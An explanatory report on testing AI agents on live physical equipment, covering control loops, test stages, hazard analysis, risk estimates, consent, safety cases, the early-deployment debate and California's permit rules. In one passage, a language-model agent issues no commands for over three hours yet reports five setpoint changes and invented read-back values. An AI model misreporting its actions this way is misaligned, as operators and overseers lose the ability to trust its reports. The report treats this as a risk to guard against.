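# Testing AI agents on physical systems in live operation

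## What a live test of an AI agent on physical equipment involves

A live test of an AI agent is a trial on real equipment during its normal use, or among people who are not part of the trial. An agent here is an AI system that chooses actions based on what it observes. It may be a controller that learned its behaviour in a simulator, the software that drives a car or moves a robot arm, or a language model that issues commands through software tools. Engineers normally try such systems in simulation and on test benches first, but some important facts about them emerge only in a real plant or on a real street. It is difficult to discover these while keeping the plant running and the street open.

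People already run AI agents on physical equipment in live operation. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language models change settings on an air-handling plant in Korea that several research groups use every day. At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several learned agents directly control the removal of acid gases, according to Yokogawa (2025), the company that supplied them.

### The layers between an agent and the physical world

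Plants, vehicles and robots already have control systems that turn decisions into motion, and an AI agent connects to these systems at some level. Their basic unit is the control loop. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a US government reference on the computers that run physical equipment, describes a loop with three working parts. A sensor measures something, such as room temperature, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a setpoint, the target value it has been given, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, makes the correction, and the sensor measures again.

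Control loops are nested, with a slower supervisory loop choosing the setpoint and a faster loop below it holding the process there. According to NIST, cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. In industry, the fast loops often run on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a dedicated computer that repeats its control program on a strict schedule.

The Korean plant dries and conditions air for a test chamber, and a PLC runs its chiller, heaters and humidifier. Operators change setpoints from a screen, and the PLC adjusts the equipment to meet them. Neither an operator nor an agent with the operator's access controls the heaters directly. When the supply-air setpoint is raised by a degree, the chamber warms by only about 0.15 to 0.2 °C, with a time constant of about three hours (the time it takes to cover roughly two thirds of the change).

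The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it brings a plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold, whatever the normal controls are doing. NIST notes that such systems are typical of chemical, refinery and nuclear processes, and that engineers historically kept them physically separate from the other controls, although some modern ones exchange data with those controls. An agent under test should not be part of this system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies write in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

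### Three kinds of agent

A learned controller takes in numbers and outputs numbers at regular intervals. Its developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries actions, mostly in a simulator, and shifts towards those that earn a higher score. The controller can operate among the fast control loops, sending continuous commands to valves or motors, or one level above them.

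*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that controls the heating network of a research factory. The agent operates a level above the PLC, which still handles pumps, valves and low-level temperature control. Every 180 seconds, it chooses a setting for each of two combined heat and power units, a boiler and a storage tank. The heat and power units and the boiler can each be off or run at one of two preset levels, and the tank can charge, discharge or idle, which gives 81 combinations. The designers deliberately kept the options coarse, giving up some possible savings for steadier operation.

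The same network illustrates two common terms in this field. A runtime monitor tracks the system's state and takes control from the agent before the system becomes unsafe. A fallback controller is the simple, well-understood controller that then takes over. In the factory, the building's automation system monitors a buffer tank that has to stay between 45 and 85 °C during production. If the temperature leaves that range, the old rule-based controller takes over, and the agent resumes once the tank has recovered.

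Robots and vehicles run on a policy, a rule (now usually a neural network) that maps what the agent observes to what it does next. The policy takes in camera images and other readings and outputs steering, braking or joint movements, often many times a second. Motor controllers still operate below the policy, but there is less between a bad decision and a moving object than in a heating plant. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) also places in this group vision-language-action models, which apply what a model has learned from internet-scale data to motor actions.

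A vehicle's surroundings change far more than a boiler's, so the vehicle's developers state where it is meant to work. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes this statement, called the operational design domain, as the environment, road and technical constraints under which the vehicle should operate normally. Testers of any agent need similar but usually much tighter operating limits, which are the places, conditions, values and rates of change within which the agent may act during a test.

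A language-model agent reads text and writes text, and ordinary software turns some of that text into commands. It is slow. Du and Chan therefore treat it as a supervisor that acts every few seconds or minutes above a loop that runs in milliseconds. In simplified form, their model is

$$u(t) = \kappa\big(x(t);\ \theta(t_k)\big), \qquad t_k \le t < t_{k+1}$$

where $x$ is the state of the equipment, $u$ the command to the actuators and $\kappa$ the fast controller. The language model supplies only $\theta$, which might be a setpoint or a constraint, at the moments $t_k$. Between those moments the last value stays in force, and it also stays in force if a call to the model fails. There is a catch in the timing: the model needs a while to answer, so each new $\theta$ rests on measurements that are already out of date when it arrives.

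Sources differ somewhat on how much authority such an agent should have. CISA places language models mostly in a company's business networks, where they work on data exported from the plant. The agents in Joo and Kim's trial wrote setpoints to the plant itself, at least two levels lower in the hierarchy that CISA uses. A command filter, which is software outside the agent, checked each command against the operating limits before accepting or refusing it. The filter refused 25 of the 61 commands it received in 14 live runs.

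*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) recommends a stricter arrangement for plants that have developed a fault. The model only proposes actions, and a separate validator checks each one against the plant's permitted states or simulates its effects. After a fixed number of failed attempts, an engineered fallback takes over. In both designs, the agent's output reaches the equipment only through code that the agent does not control. The validator can catch more problems, though, because the plant may be unable to reach a setpoint even when it is within the permitted range.

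### Open loop and closed loop

In a closed loop, the agent's actions change the system and so change what the agent sees next. In an open loop they do not. (Engineers also call equipment "open loop" when it simply follows fixed settings, which is how NIST uses the term.)

Suppose an agent has to heat a room from 18 °C to 20 °C. Once a minute it checks the temperature, and if the room is too cold it turns the heater up a notch. The room takes twenty minutes to respond. If the agent is run in open loop, on last week's temperature record from an ordinary thermostat, every suggestion looks sensible because the agent calls for more heat when the room was cold. When it is connected to the heater, however, it turns the power up about twenty times before the first notch has any effect. The room overshoots badly, and the agent has to cope with temperatures that last week's record does not contain.

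In industrial tests on recorded data, the controller's advice also has no effect on the states it receives next. In *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025), a controller gives advice at each step of a real production batch, and the test then moves to the next recorded state regardless of that advice. Unlike the states in a simulator, the recorded states are all real.

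One night during Joo and Kim's live runs, an agent raised the humidity setpoint from 5% to 6%. The dew point then climbed towards the upper part of its target band, and the agent lowered the setpoint to 5.5%. An open-loop test could not have produced the second command, because the agent gave it in response to the effect of the first.

A loop can also be open when everyone believes it is closed. In another run, the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes. During that time it reported making five setpoint changes and, for four of them, gave values it had supposedly read back from the plant.

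### How physical tests differ from software tests

Physical equipment carries the effects of earlier use into each test, whereas a tester of ordinary software can restart a program from the same state every time and restore a backup after a crash. Lademann and colleagues could choose the starting temperatures in their simulator, but on the real network each experiment began from whatever state the factory was in. Joo and Kim had the same problem. Their agents reached the target in 12 of 14 runs, and both failures began with a chamber that was unusually warm after other people's daytime experiments. The agent hardly acted in one of those runs, and a series of refused commands ended the other early, so it is unclear whether the target was reachable on those days. In manufacturing, the raw material also varies from batch to batch, so no two tests are exactly alike.

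Stopping equipment can also disrupt operations. NIST warns that rebooting, the standard remedy in an office network, is usually unacceptable in a plant, where operators may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Some actions also cause irreversible damage, either suddenly, as in a collision, or through gradual wear. The maker of the factory's heat and power units specifies a mean running time of at least three hours because frequent starts wear the machines out. An agent that switched them on and off every few minutes might appear to save money and trigger no alarm. Lademann and colleagues describe a rule that blocks such frequent switching.

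How much delay matters depends on the process. A car at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres during a two-second pause, but the same pause makes little difference to a chamber that takes hours to warm. Vyas and colleagues therefore base the time budget on the process, and consider a model hosted in a distant data centre acceptable for slow supervisory tasks that allow tens of seconds for each decision. CISA is more wary of anything that influences control directly, since a problem can escalate before the operators notice it.

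A live test can also put bystanders at risk. Li and colleagues point out that the objects around a vehicle on a public road are real traffic participants, and those people never agreed to take part. Sometimes the only person at risk is a colleague with an experiment in the same chamber. Joo and Kim's filter checks whether a person has recently changed a setting before it lets the agent change one. For physical systems, NIST puts human safety first and protection of the process second, whereas the first concern for ordinary information systems is the data.

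### The usual stages

Engineers approach a live test in steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical sequence for learned controllers: offline evaluation, stress tests in a simulator, replay on a digital twin (a simulation matched to one particular installation), shadow mode, limited deployment with guardrails, and full deployment. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for data-centre cooling systems, puts a physical testbed before shadow mode and then plans supervised control of a non-critical part of the site. CISA asks for tests on dedicated equipment first, then on realistic non-production systems that include real hardware, and on production systems last. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the agents at Fadhili trained in a simulator and then passed a reliability check before engineers connected them to the plant's control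 system in three phases.

These sequences differ in detail, and they are plans and advice more than findings. The table merges them and also includes advisory mode, in which the agent proposes actions and a person decides whether to take them. In CISA's version, the recommendations go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes.

| Stage | Who holds control | What testers can learn | What can come to harm |
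|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agent, over a model of the equipment | Gross errors; behaviour in rare or dangerous situations; which of many versions is best | Nothing physical, though a wrong model breeds false confidence |
| Hardware on a bench or closed track | The agent, over real hardware in surroundings that the testers arrange | Effects of real delays, noisy sensors and imperfect actuators | The test hardware and the staff near it |
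| Shadow mode | The existing controller or operator; the agent's decisions go only into a log | How the agent's choices compare with actual practice on live data, but not where they would have led | Very little, if the data link cannot carry commands back |
| Advisory mode | A person, who accepts or rejects each proposal | Whether proposals make sense to operators, and what the accepted ones do | The process, if the person accepts a bad proposal |
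| Closed loop within narrow limits | The agent, inside operating limits that other components enforce | How the agent handles the consequences of its own actions | Equipment, product and people nearby, as far as the limits allow |
| Wider limits | The agent, over more values, places or hours | Rare events, seasonal changes, gradual wear | The same things, more of them and for longer |

A bench can be as simple as the small laboratory kit in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), where language-model agents set the power of two heaters while a fan blew on one of them. The equivalent for vehicles is a closed course, where the other cars follow a script. According to Li and colleagues, testers can control the surroundings most in simulation, less on a closed course, and least on the public road.

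Each successive stage in the table tests the agent in conditions closer to those in which it will have to work, but its mistakes can also do more harm.

The factory heating network suggests why engineers run live tests despite the drawbacks. Over a two-day check, its simulator came within 6% of the measured electricity and 5% of the measured gas. The agent ran stably on the real network but still performed significantly worse than it had in simulation.

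The people responsible have to justify each step before they take it. They may do so in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or a test is acceptably safe in stated conditions. Part of that evidence is the record so far, which testers count in units of exposure such as miles, hours or commands. Joo and Kim's 61 commands are enough to show that a language model will quite often request things it is not allowed to have, but far too few to estimate how often something rare and serious would happen.

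## Deciding whether a live test is worth its risk

A live test exposes equipment and bystanders to an agent whose behaviour its developers do not yet fully know, so it needs a justification separate from any later argument for using the agent regularly. In *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) argued that agents can operate safely in the real world only if people can first test them there safely. Their agents worked on the open internet, not on machinery, but the difficulties are similar. Sandboxed tests miss much of what happens outside, and both the agents and their surroundings keep changing. The researchers compared their situation to that of the biologists who drew up containment rules for recombinant DNA at Asilomar in 1975, and they aimed their safeguards mainly at irreversible harm.

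Before a team asks for permission to run a live test, it has to state what it wants to find out and show that no safer stage of testing would reveal it. It also has to list what could go wrong, establish who would be harmed and whether they agreed to that risk, and decide what would make it stop the test.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital pharmacy keeps medicines in a walk-in cold store that must stay between 2 and 8 °C. Staff adjust its setpoint by hand. The hospital wants a language-model agent to cool the store a little when electricity is cheap and let it warm a little when it is expensive. The hospital proposes a two-week trial of about 200 commands.

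### The question and the safer stages

A live test needs a specific question to justify its risk, such as "Can the agent cut the electricity bill while the air stays between 3 and 7 °C and staff use the door as usual?" With that question, the team knows what to measure and what would count as failure, which "Does the agent work?" leaves too vague. The British Standards Institution's specification *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing* (2020), since replaced by a newer edition, similarly requires the organisation running a road trial to write down the trial's objectives, the operating conditions it will challenge, and pass or fail criteria for each scenario.

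A test also has to be one that the agent could fail. Li and colleagues describe a car that meets a green light at a distance that lets it drive through without changing speed. A careful car and a reckless one would both pass the test. A test of the cold store during a mild fortnight without deliveries would have the same problem.

The team can then split the question into parts and test each one at the safest stage that can answer it. A simulation can show whether the agent reads the electricity tariff correctly. Shadow mode can show whether it proposes sensible setpoints on real readings. To test how the agent responds to the effects of its own commands, the team could have it run a spare cold store filled with bottles of water. That leaves very little for the live test, perhaps only how staff use the door on a busy morning, and the hospital may decide that learning this isn't worth putting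 medicine at risk for two weeks.

Rare dangers should mostly be tested in the safer stages too. Li and colleagues consider driving on public roads necessary, but say it covers rare incidents badly. A simulator contains only what somebody thought to put in it, so it could also miss unusual events. For example, Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, describe a Google test car that met a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom.

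Results from a safer stage may also be weaker evidence than they appear. Testers often assume that an autopilot that passes a hard version of a manoeuvre will pass easier ones. Li and colleagues checked this assumption and a related one on eight open autopilots, and most did not satisfy them.

### Listing the hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, suits agents well because it examines a system one command at a time. Analysts first name the loss they want to avoid (spoiled medicine) and the hazards that lead to it (air above 8 °C or below 2 °C). They then draw the control loop, which here runs from the agent through the command filter to the refrigeration controller and compressor, and back through a temperature sensor. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it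 for the wrong length of time. Finally, they look for what could cause each of these dangerous cases.

| How the command goes wrong | What happens in the cold store | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| It does not come when the store needs it | The setpoint stays at 7 °C after the expensive hours, and a warm delivery pushes the air above 8 °C | The call to the language model failed, and the last setpoint stayed in force |
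| It comes when it is dangerous | The agent raises the setpoint while staff hold the door open to unload | No sensor tells the agent that the door is open |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent lowers the setpoint only after the air has passed 8 °C | The agent is working from old readings |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The agent cools the store ahead of the expensive hours and keeps it cold until vials near the fan freeze | The only sensor hangs by the door, where the air is warmer |

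Most of the causes could be addressed cheaply, for example with a setpoint that expires after an hour, a switch on the door or a second sensor near the fan. In all four rows, the medicine spoils even though the refrigeration still works and the compressor follows the controller's commands.

Process plants more often use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through the plant section by section and applies guide words such as "more", "less", "none" and "reverse" to flow, pressure and temperature. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it and what would follow. HAZOP is good at finding blocked pipes and leaking valves. If a plant already has a HAZOP, a team testing an agent there can keep that study and add STPA for the agent's commands.

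BSI lets the people running the trial choose their method, but requires them to describe it, to examine interactions with other road users in particular, and to record their assumptions about how those road users will behave.

### Who bears the risk

BSI's list of affected parties includes the safety operator, passengers, other road users, road workers and third parties. In the pharmacy, patients face the most risk. They could receive a spoiled dose, and they gain nothing from a lower electricity bill.

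Goedicke and colleagues apply the rules of medical research to road tests. In their view, these tests meet the definition of research in the US regulations that protect human subjects. Those regulations cover federally funded work, so they do not bind most companies. The ethical principles behind them require researchers to obtain informed consent, minimise harm, and share burdens and benefits fairly. Pedestrians, unlike passengers, have no chance to consent before they encounter a test car. The burdens and benefits are also shared unevenly, because people near the cars carry the risk now while the company gets most of the knowledge.

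Goedicke and colleagues borrow their approach to consent from emergency medicine. An unconscious patient cannot agree to try a new device, so US rules let a review board approve such research case by case, on conditions that include consulting the community beforehand and publishing the results. They argue that public authorities could take on the board's role for road tests, provided that companies give them enough data to make an informed decision.

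Such approval by proxy does not satisfy everyone. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) collects comments by San Francisco residents about robotaxis in their streets. "We did not consent to this," one wrote, and others compared themselves to guinea pigs and lab rats. People who write in are hardly a representative sample, but the comments suggest that a test can have official permission without public agreement.

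In a factory or a laboratory, the team can often ask the people who share the equipment whether they accept the risk. Where it cannot ask the people at risk, it can reduce their exposure and have someone without a stake in the project review the plan. BSI suggests an ethics committee for trials, with independent members if the ethical impact warrants them. The law may separately require a permit.

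### Stopping rules

The team should write its stopping rules before the first command. People who have put months into a trial can easily persuade themselves that a near miss doesn't count. The rules should specify what ends the test, who may end it and what state the equipment then returns to. BSI calls that state the minimal risk condition and requires a process for reaching it when a hazard or an abort condition arises.

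As a fallback, the cold store could return to its old fixed setpoint of 5 °C, with staff in charge again. The test would stop if the air temperature left the 3 to 7 °C band, if a dangerous command got past the command filter (even if another safeguard then caught it), or if the log failed. It would also stop once the team had its answer, since continuing would add risk without benefit.

### Estimating the risk

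A rough estimate multiplies three quantities:

$$E = N \times p \times q$$

Here $E$ is the expected number of harmful events, $N$ the number of exposures, $p$ the chance that the agent takes a dangerous action in one exposure, and $q$ the chance that every barrier then fails. When $E$ is well below 1, it is close to the probability of at least one harmful event.

Suppose that 5% of the pharmacy agent's 200 commands are dangerous, which makes ten. There are two barriers, a command filter and a runtime monitor, and each fails 1% of the time. (All these figures are invented.) If the barriers fail independently, then

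$$E = 200 \times 0.05 \times (0.01 \times 0.01) = 0.001$$

or one harmful event in a thousand such trials.

Now let 10% of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables both. Both barriers then fail either because of the shared cause or, much more rarely, through separate faults that happen to coincide:

$$q = 0.1 \times 0.01 + (0.9 \times 0.01)^2 = 0.001 + 0.000081 \approx 0.0011$$

With ten dangerous commands, $E$ is about 0.011, eleven times the earlier figure.

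The team should plan with 0.011. The shared fraction of 10% is a guess, but 0.001 assumes that the fraction is zero, which is nearly always wrong. If the filter and the monitor both read the sensor by the door and it sticks at 5 °C, the filter will allow a further rise and the monitor will detect nothing wrong. A power cut, a network fault or one engineer's misunderstanding can also disable both. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) make the same criticism of statistical arguments from road testing, which treat failures as random and independent when some are neither. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes how a defective software update, an overloaded phone network or a power cut that puts out traffic lights can affect hundreds of cars at once.

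The two calculations also lead to different spending decisions. If the barriers failed independently, adding a third with the same 1% failure rate would make the trial a hundred times safer. But if the shared cause also disables the third barrier, $E$ falls only from 0.0108 to 0.0100. Using a separate sensor instead to cut the shared fraction from 10% to 1% would lower $E$ to about 0.002.

It is hard to establish how often a barrier will fail. Naihin and colleagues built a monitor from a language model to stop unsafe or off-task actions, and in their evaluation it missed 1.7% of the outputs it should have caught. However, those outputs came from a set of 57 that they had written by hand, because they had found no unsafe outputs among the 100 real ones they inspected. The evaluation therefore does not show how often the monitor would miss a danger that nobody had imagined.

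When one of the barriers is a person, $q$ also depends on $p$. Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that testers have to judge how well supervisors handle the particular failures they will face. A supervisor who has watched an agent behave well for weeks may be slower to catch a mistake, so a better agent does not necessarily make the test safer.

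The team can also use the estimate to decide when to stop the trial. At a 5% rate, the first 50 commands should include two or three dangerous ones. Eight or more would occur in only about 3 of 1,000 such trials, so if the team counts eight, its value for $p$ is almost certainly too low and the trial is riskier than the one it approved.

### How much risk is acceptable

An expected 0.011 spoiled batches means little until the hospital compares it with something.

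One common standard is that the agent should do no worse than the present operator. Suppose that staff who set the temperature by hand have spoiled a batch about once in ten years. Their chance of spoiling one in any two weeks is then roughly 0.004. The agent meets the standard under the optimistic estimate of 0.001, but not under the planning figure of 0.011. The version with a separate sensor, at 0.002, also meets it.

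On the road, the present operator is a human driver, and Koopman and Widen describe why that comparison is hard to make. In Pennsylvania, the fatality rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous types of road than on the safest. A new robotaxi also has safety equipment that many older cars lack, such as automatic emergency braking, which could make the vehicle look safer than average even if the computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. Goodall (2021) describes a vehicle that only matches the average as "somewhere between drunk and sober", because national crash rates include drunk and distracted driving.

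Another standard is to reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, which British engineers shorten to ALARP. BSI's definition requires every measure unless the money, time and effort it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This is easy to apply to the cold store. A second sensor is cheap, so a trial without one fails this standard, whatever the estimated risk. But ALARP doesn't set a numerical limit on tolerable risk. A team could take every reasonable measure and still have a trial that nobody should run, so BSI also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable.

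An absolute ceiling on risk protects people even where the present operator is bad, and it allows no exceptions for promised benefits. Koopman (2023), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, lists one version, minimum endogenous mortality, under which a new system may add only minimally to the risks that people already face. The hospital might rule that no trial may carry more than a 1 in 100 chance of spoiling a batch. But the limit chosen is somewhat arbitrary, and a very low one may be impossible to verify in a short trial.

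There is little reason to choose just one of these standards. Koopman's 2026 essay *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* proposes treating safety requirements as separate constraints, all of which a vehicle must meet, so a good score on one cannot make up for failure on another. By that rule, the pharmacy trial should go ahead only with the separate sensor.

### The safety case for a test

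The team sets out this reasoning in a safety case. A safety case for a finished product has to support a much broader claim than one for a live test. In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) say that the case for an automated vehicle must show, at design time, that the remaining risk will be reasonable throughout the intended operating conditions. Their safety case structure includes arguments about the vehicle, the process that produced it, its compliance with standards and laws, the context, and the soundness of the argument itself.

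A safety case for a test covers one version of the agent, in named places, for a stated period, with particular people watching. It can allow for mistakes by the agent. Koopman and Osyk base theirs on the human supervisor, who must be alert, able to respond in time, and able to handle the failure properly. The agent must also fail in ways that a person can supervise. Under this argument, a car that often drifts slowly out of its lane may be acceptable, while one that very occasionally swerves without warning may not be.

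BSI's 2020 specification requires evidence that the safety driver has enough time to diagnose a problem and respond, that the vehicle can operate safely within its intended conditions, and that any machine-learning component makes reliable decisions. Taken literally, the last two requirements would make testers prove in advance part of what they want to find out. In practice, they can offer results from earlier stages and rely on the safety driver to handle risks those results don't rule out.

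The current edition of BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials*, published in March 2026, applies only to trials with a safety driver or operator inside the vehicle who can intervene immediately. The 2020 edition also covered remote operators. The current edition includes requirements for the override controls, since a supervisor offers no protection if the brake pedal does not reliably take control back from the computer. ISHN's *BSI makes PAS 1881:2026 update draft available for public consultation* also lists changes to route assessments, the treatment of modified vehicles and how testers prioritise their responses to incidents and near misses.

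A safety case for a test goes out of date quickly. BSI's 2020 guidance suggests updating it after a change in hardware or software, an incident, a near miss or an increase in complexity. A successful trial also supports a narrower conclusion than people may want to draw. If a car with a safety driver completes 10,000 miles without a crash, that is evidence about the car and driver together, so a developer who wants to remove the driver needs a new argument.

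### The dispute over early deployment on roads

So far, this report has treated the risk of a test only as something to reduce. Some people argue that being too cautious with a technology that could save many lives also leads to deaths.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) includes the argument that even cars not quite as safe as human drivers might save lives overall if developers used early deployment to improve them rapidly. The blog post *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* applies the same reasoning, as a theoretical exercise, to a technology that improves faster when its developers take more risk.

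In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated how many lives would be saved by introducing autonomous cars before they are nearly perfect. They modelled early and late introduction in 500 possible futures. RAND's summary, *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), gives an example. In the early scenario, consumers can buy cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035, account for 80% of US miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the late scenario, regulators insist on near perfection and the cars arrive in 2040. People adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures, and in the short run in most of them.

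No such car went on sale in 2020, and the model was never a forecast. It does show that the argument's strength depends on the assumption that cars improve mainly by driving many miles among the public. If simulation and supervised trials could produce the same car by 2035, the cautious regulators would have a shorter wait and the gap would shrink.

The premise that the car is already 10% safer is also hard to establish. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached a given level of safety. Koopman and Widen, who criticise the report, put the US rate at about one death per 74 million miles, at a time when robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each. In 2026 Koopman still held that no company had enough data for a credible conclusion about fatalities, although he accepted that the industry had made progress on fair comparisons.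 Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo agree that the public record is inadequate, because the crash reports that companies file with the US road safety regulator lack figures such as miles travelled. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a crash rate from those reports alone, which strengthens Goedicke and colleagues' case for compulsory data sharing.

Another objection is that live tests can put today's pedestrians in extra danger to make tomorrow's safer. Koopman and Widen call this a transfer of risk from future to present road users, and say it can happen during tests as well as after launch. They cite a test car that killed someone in 2018, long before a death would have been expected at human fatality rates. Koopman (2023) lists the claim that future gains justify taking chances among overstated industry arguments, and recommends a "do no harm" policy instead.

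In a 2026 essay, Koopman imagines that robotaxis replace every human driver and US road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But in this scenario, everyone killed is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding robotaxi that has run a red light. Koopman expects that the public would reject this, and thinks they would be right to.

Defenders of early deployment make the serious point that delay harms people too. Mark Rosekind, then the chief US road safety regulator, noted that 35,200 people had died on American roads in the previous year and asked how many more would die during a wait for perfect cars. Those people had not really consented to the risk from human drivers either. Koopman concedes that his constraints may mean saving somewhat fewer lives at first. A reader who replied to his essay pointed out that robotaxis also let some people make trips they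 otherwise couldn't, a benefit that crash counts leave out.

The two camps are closer in practice than their slogans. Kalra thought the right moment probably lay between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", because one bad crash could provoke a backlash that stopped the whole industry. Her husband was then president of Nuro, which develops autonomous vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the report. Koopman sees no reason to wait for perfection once a vehicle meets every constraint. They still disagree about whether lower total harm can justify a higher risk for one group, which more data will not settle.

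The moderate argument supports testing less than it may seem to, because Kalra and Groves assume a car that is already safer than the average driver, while people usually test an agent because they don't yet know whether it is safer than the present operator. Only the bolder claim of 2016 would justify knowingly exposing the public to something worse than a human driver, and that claim depends most heavily on benefits that nobody has demonstrated. A supervised test avoids much of the problem, because a poor agent with good barriers around it may be no more dangerous than the present operator. The pharmacy can't argue that testing sooner would save lives, because a month's delay to fit the second sensor would only lose the hospital a month's savings on electricity.

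## Permissions and legal duties for live tests

A team with a sound safety case may still need someone else's permission to run its test. On public roads, a regulator often has to approve the trial in advance. A chemical plant usually approves its own trials under a written procedure that inspectors can check later. A small installation like the pharmacy's cold store may need no outside approval for the agent, but the hospital must still follow the rules on storing medicines.

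### California's road permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted its current rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver in the vehicle and then without a driver before it can apply for commercial deployment. Each stage requires its own permit.

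The full requirements for the first two stages are in the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. Before testing a vehicle on public roads, the manufacturer must have tested it in controlled conditions that resemble the intended operating conditions as closely as practicable. The manufacturer also needs trained drivers with good records, a list of its test vehicles with the software version in each, and proof that it can pay $5 million in damages. It may carry members of the public during tests but may not charge them.

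To move up a stage, the manufacturer has to accumulate miles in autonomous mode:

| Vehicle | Miles with a safety driver, before driverless tests | Driverless miles, before deployment | Miles with a safety driver, before a change to the driverless permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed (up to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Light | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Heavy (10,001 pounds or more) | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

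The driverless figures come from Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) and an analysis by another law firm, Covington. Truck makers may drive up to 400,000 of their first 500,000 miles in other states. The supervised miles must cover the full range of intended operating conditions, so a company can't drive them all on one quiet highway. Deaths are so rare that 50,000 miles provide almost no evidence about how often they would occur, so the DMV needs other evidence too.

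Much of that evidence comes from the safety case, which a manufacturer now has to describe in every permit application. The description covers up to 14 topics, including cybersecurity, maintenance and the response to a crash. Four topics (operating conditions, remote operations, dealings with first responders, and misuse) apply only to driverless tests and deployment. The DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it wants an account of how the evidence supports the argument, not all of the evidence, which may be long and highly technical. The department can ask outside experts to help with the review. Covington points out that the rules do not define the "unreasonable risk" that a manufacturer has to rule out, so the DMV has wide discretion.

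California's definition of a safety case covers only the driving system, and the state regulates the safety driver's training and record separately. A tester would benefit from arguing explicitly that the system and the driver are safe together.

Seven kinds of change require a modified driverless permit: a different level of automation, a new type of road, a new area, a new vehicle model, different days or hours, a change to the conditions in which the vehicle may not drive, and an increase of more than 15 mph in top speed. A software update is not on the list. A company may therefore have to show 25,000 supervised miles to start its cars an hour earlier in the morning, but not to replace the neural network that drives them. BSI's guidance, by contrast, treats a software change as a reason to update the safety case.

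California DMV rules also require a company to be able to clear its self-driving vehicles from emergencies. Officials at a fire, for example, can send an electronic message that closes an area to these vehicles. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, but the rules set no deadline for the vehicles to be out. The DMV has applied this requirement since July 2026 to vehicles under 10,001 pounds, including those with a safety driver. A test team therefore needs someone on duty, and a way to reach every vehicle at once, whenever its cars are on the road.

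Companies used to report every disengagement, meaning every time the vehicle left autonomous mode. The DMV decided that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies testing with a driver will instead file monthly reports of cases in which the driver took over because of a system failure. The new reports should contain fewer irrelevant events, but the company now has to judge which takeovers reflect a failure. If a driver brakes early because the car "felt wrong", the takeover may have prevented a crash and still go unreported, so a careful team would keep its own log of every takeover.

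### The regulator's powers and the challenge in court

When something goes wrong, the DMV can restrict a trial without ending it. It can reduce the number of vehicles, limit their speed, confine them to certain places, hours or weather, or require a driver in the car again. It normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending or revoking a permit, but must act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. To have a restriction lifted, the manufacturer submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

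In November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing on any freeway in the state because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that the department called this an imminent hazard. Waymo had suspended its freeway trips earlier that year and could still use surface streets, so the ban's main effect was probably that Waymo could no longer decide when to return to freeways.

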